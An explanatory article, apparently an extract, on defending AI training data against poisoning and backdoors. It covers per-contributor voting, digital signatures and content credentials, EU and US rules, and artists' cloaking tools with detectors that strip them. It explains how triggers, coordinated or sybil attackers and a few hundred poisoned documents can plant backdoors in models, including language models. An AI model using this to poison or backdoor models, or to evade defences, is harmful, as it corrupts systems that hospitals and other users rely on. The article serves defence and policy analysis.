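In the experiments, each attacker supplied 10% of the images, all with a clearly visible trigger and a false label. The table gives accuracy with one attacker.

| Data | One ordinary model, clean images | One ordinary model, images with trigger | Model per contributor, clean images | Model per contributor, images with trigger |
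|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 9.8% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 93.5% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |

The ordinary model was a different network with a simpler training method, so the gains on clean photographs and signs don't show that the defence improves accuracy. The results on images with the trigger are still impressive, with accuracy of at least 92.5% on photographs when three of the five contributors were attackers.

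The vote withstood three malicious contributors out of five because each attacker had a different trigger and a different target label, so any one trigger fooled only one model. Three attackers who agreed on a trigger and a label would probably have outvoted the two honest contributors. One attacker with three accounts could do the same, but Dawson and colleagues didn't test this.

### What a signature proves

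Both methods need reliable records of origin. A digital signature provides one by tying a sample to whoever holds a secret key. A common type, the Schnorr signature, builds on the exchange in which a client proves that it knows the number $x$ in $y=g^x$. The contributor keeps $x$ secret and publishes $y$. To sign a sample $m$, it picks a random number $k$ and calculates

$$a=g^k,\qquad e=H(a,m),\qquad s=k+ex$$

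where $H$ is a cryptographic hash. The signature consists of $a$ and $s$. Anyone can calculate $e$ again from the sample and check that

$$g^s=a\,y^e$$

This example uses numbers far too small to be secure, and powers of 2 wrap around at 23. The secret key is 3, so the public key is 2³ = 8. The contributor picks $k=5$ and gets $a=2^5=32$, which wraps around to 9. If the hash is 4, then $s=5+4\times3=17$. Both $2^{17}$ and $9\times8^4$ wrap around to 18, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the sample and the hash becomes 5, then $9\times8^5$ wraps around to 6 instead of 18, and the check fails.

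Content credentials attach a signed record to a photograph or video, which can name its creator and list the edits and the tools used. The US National Security Agency and its partners recommend both content credentials and digital signatures in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They want the original version of a dataset to be signed, and each later revision to be signed by the person who made it. They prefer signature methods that serve the same purpose as the Schnorr signature but, unlike it, would withstand a quantum computer.

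A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed this exact sample, not that the sample is harmless. The key may be stolen, and an honest firm can sign a poisoned batch without noticing. A camera can sign a genuine photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it, and someone else can later label the photograph "speed limit". The agencies likewise warn that content credentials alone can't establish whether content is true.

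Signatures are more useful after something has gone wrong, because an operator who discovers one poisoned sample can find everything else with the same signature. Hash checks on web datasets also reveal changes to a file, but they don't show who made the file. A missing signature is weak evidence of anything, since most people have never signed what they publish, and anyone can remove the credentials from a file.

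### Anonymity, fake identities and small contributors

Dawson and colleagues point out that contributors don't have to give their names, because an anonymous tag is enough to group samples. But a tag still links all of a person's samples, so someone who recognises one of them can find the rest. This risk matters more for medical questions than for photographs of traffic signs. A new tag for every sample would prevent the linking, but the operator could no longer group them.

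Anonymous tags also make it easy for one person to pose as many. An operator can ask for an identity document, a payment or a phone number, each of which makes fake accounts harder to create but discourages some honest contributors. An independent body could instead check each person's identity once and issue a credential that doesn't reveal it, but everyone would have to trust that body to issue only one per person. A federation of ten hospitals avoids the problem because its members already know one another.

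Limits on the number of documents per source depend on the same checks. If a developer accepts at most 100 documents from each source, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents must control at least three sources. This is a serious obstacle if every source must be an established publisher, but it hardly hinders an attacker who can register a new source with a free email address.

People with little data can be at a disadvantage even when everyone is honest. In the experiments by Dawson and colleagues, every contributor held at least a tenth of the dataset. Nobody can train a useful model from one person's 20 labelled photographs, even with other people's unlabelled images. The operator could combine many small contributors into one group, but a single attacker would then poison the group's model. Testing by source also works poorly for small contributors, because removing 20 samples from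 a large collection has too small an effect to measure.

The agencies advise operators to use authoritative sources as far as possible. For web data, they suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder, but it also excludes an illustrator's new drawing that appears on only one site and much writing in languages with few websites.

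### Where official texts place the duty

The EU's AI Act makes providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, responsible for defending against data poisoning. Contributors have no comparable duty to check or sign the data they supply. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must also have suitable practices for managing training data, including how they collected the data and where it came from. According to one of the Act's recitals, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, providers of high-risk systems should take the security measures.

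Neither article applied in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Articles 10 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

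Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those made for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The same regulation lets a provider meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by satisfying the EU's separate security rules for digital products.

Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had their own duties since 2 August 2025, when that chapter of the Act began to apply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. These duties include documenting where their training data came from and having a policy to respect copyright holders who opt out. The chapter doesn't specifically require developers to check the data for poison, which leaves a gap because these models take in the most data from strangers.

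In the United States, the guidance is voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the cybersecurity agency CISA, announces the joint guide and encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Under the guide, curators should publish hashes and certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious on release. Organisations that use the data should ask for such certificates and verify the data before accepting it. The agencies hold the users of the data ultimately responsible, and advise organisations that lack the resources for the checks not to use web-crawled datasets for now.

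Some of this advice looks weaker after later experiments. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but extra clean text made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. It may still help against planted preferences like those in *Phantom Transfer*. The guide also recommends removing statistical outliers, which stops careless attackers but not those who plan for it.

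NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, which recommends provenance records, is voluntary too.

### Altering work so that models can't learn from it

All these rules assume that contributors want the operator to have good data, but many artists and writers never agreed to supply any. Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago published in 2023, lets artists alter pictures before posting them. The alterations are hard for people to see, but a model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to associate the word in the caption with the wrong kind of image, so it may draw a cat when asked for a dog.

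Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the images that Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, produces for a single prompt. So few are enough because even a very large training set contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. The damage also spread to related words. They proposed their tool for altering pictures as a last defence against companies that ignore requests not to collect an artist's work.

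Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) pursued a similar aim for text in *TextCloak*. Their method uses a language model to rewrite questions so that people can still read and answer them, but another model gains little from fine-tuning on them. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the original or the rewritten questions.

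| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School science (ARC) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| Medical exams | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| Programming | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| Mathematics | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |

Accuracy was on average 17.7 points lower with the rewritten questions than with the originals. Two tests account for most of this difference, and the average for the other four is 6.5 points. In mathematics, the model still gained more than three quarters of what it would have gained from the original questions. The effect also varied between models. The rewritten questions lowered a larger Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 16.5%, but lowered a Mistral model's accuracy on reading comprehension by only 1.3 points.

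Mixing in clean text didn't prevent a large loss of accuracy. When only 20% of the science questions were rewritten and the rest came from a similar clean dataset, accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 91.2% without any rewritten questions. A trainer who tested the model would notice the drop and might discard the questions, as their owner wanted.

The rewriting seems to leave the text usable. Three people and three language models rated samples for signs of manipulation on a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 means none. The rewritten questions scored 2.82 and the originals 2.92. Zhao and colleagues also suggest the method for clinical records, but it would need much more caution there, because a small change of wording that hardly matters in a practice question could mislead a doctor. Their tests do not cover ordinary web pages in early training. Preparing the rewriting model took between 1.5 and 20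 hours on an expensive processor, which is reasonable for a publisher but not for most individual writers.

### Who bears the harm

The argument for self-protection is that the alternatives depend on the operator. Zhao and colleagues note that licences and instructions to web crawlers work only if companies obey them. A watermark can help to show afterwards that a company used someone's text, but doesn't prevent it. Removing the text's influence from a finished model requires the developer's cooperation. Altering a picture, by contrast, doesn't require a company's cooperation, and it affects only companies that use the picture.

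Eric Hal Schwartz's TechRadar opinion piece, *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, sympathises with artists but argues against poisoning AI training data, warning that the damage rarely stays with the intended target. Large AI companies filter their data heavily, while hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. These organisations may therefore be easier to harm, and the people who rely on their systems had no part in the dispute.

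This objection is strongest against people who flood the web with false information, because human readers will find it too. An artist who alters only their own pictures has a better case, since the changes don't mislead anyone who looks at them. But besides keeping an artist's work out of a model, Nightshade can change what the model draws for everyone who types a common word, including customers of a company that licensed nearly all its images. A charity that trains software to describe pictures to blind people could also collect altered images by accident, and is less likely than a large company to have tools to detect them.

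### One detector for attackers and artists

LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2025, detects and removes the alterations that tools such as Nightshade make to pictures. It learns what these alterations look like from examples of pictures before and after alteration. It can then estimate the alteration in a new picture and remove it, so that a model can learn from the picture almost normally. Foerster and colleagues reported that LightShed detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy. They presented it as a warning to artists not to rely on the existing tools, and as a reason to develop better ones.

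Artists are at a disadvantage because they can't change copies of a picture that others have already downloaded, while an operator can keep those copies until a better cleaning tool appears. Artists' tools also have to be public to be useful, so anyone can use them to produce as many training examples for a detector as they like. Criminals can keep their methods secret, so a detector like LightShed may work better against artists than against the attackers operators have most reason to fear.

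A detector cannot tell whether a picture of a dog that trains a model to draw cats came from a saboteur or from an illustrator who refused to take part, because the pixels could be identical. Zhao and colleagues call the company that trains the model the "attacker", and their "adaptive attacks" include paraphrasing the text. Draganov and colleagues had tested a similar step, rewriting every answer, as a defence against poison.

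An operator that detects altered pictures can protect its model by discarding them all, which loses some images but respects the illustrator's refusal. Removing the alterations and training on the pictures protects the model equally well but overrides that refusal. A signed record could make the refusal explicit, since content credentials can state whether the creator permits AI training, but the operator would still have to choose to comply.
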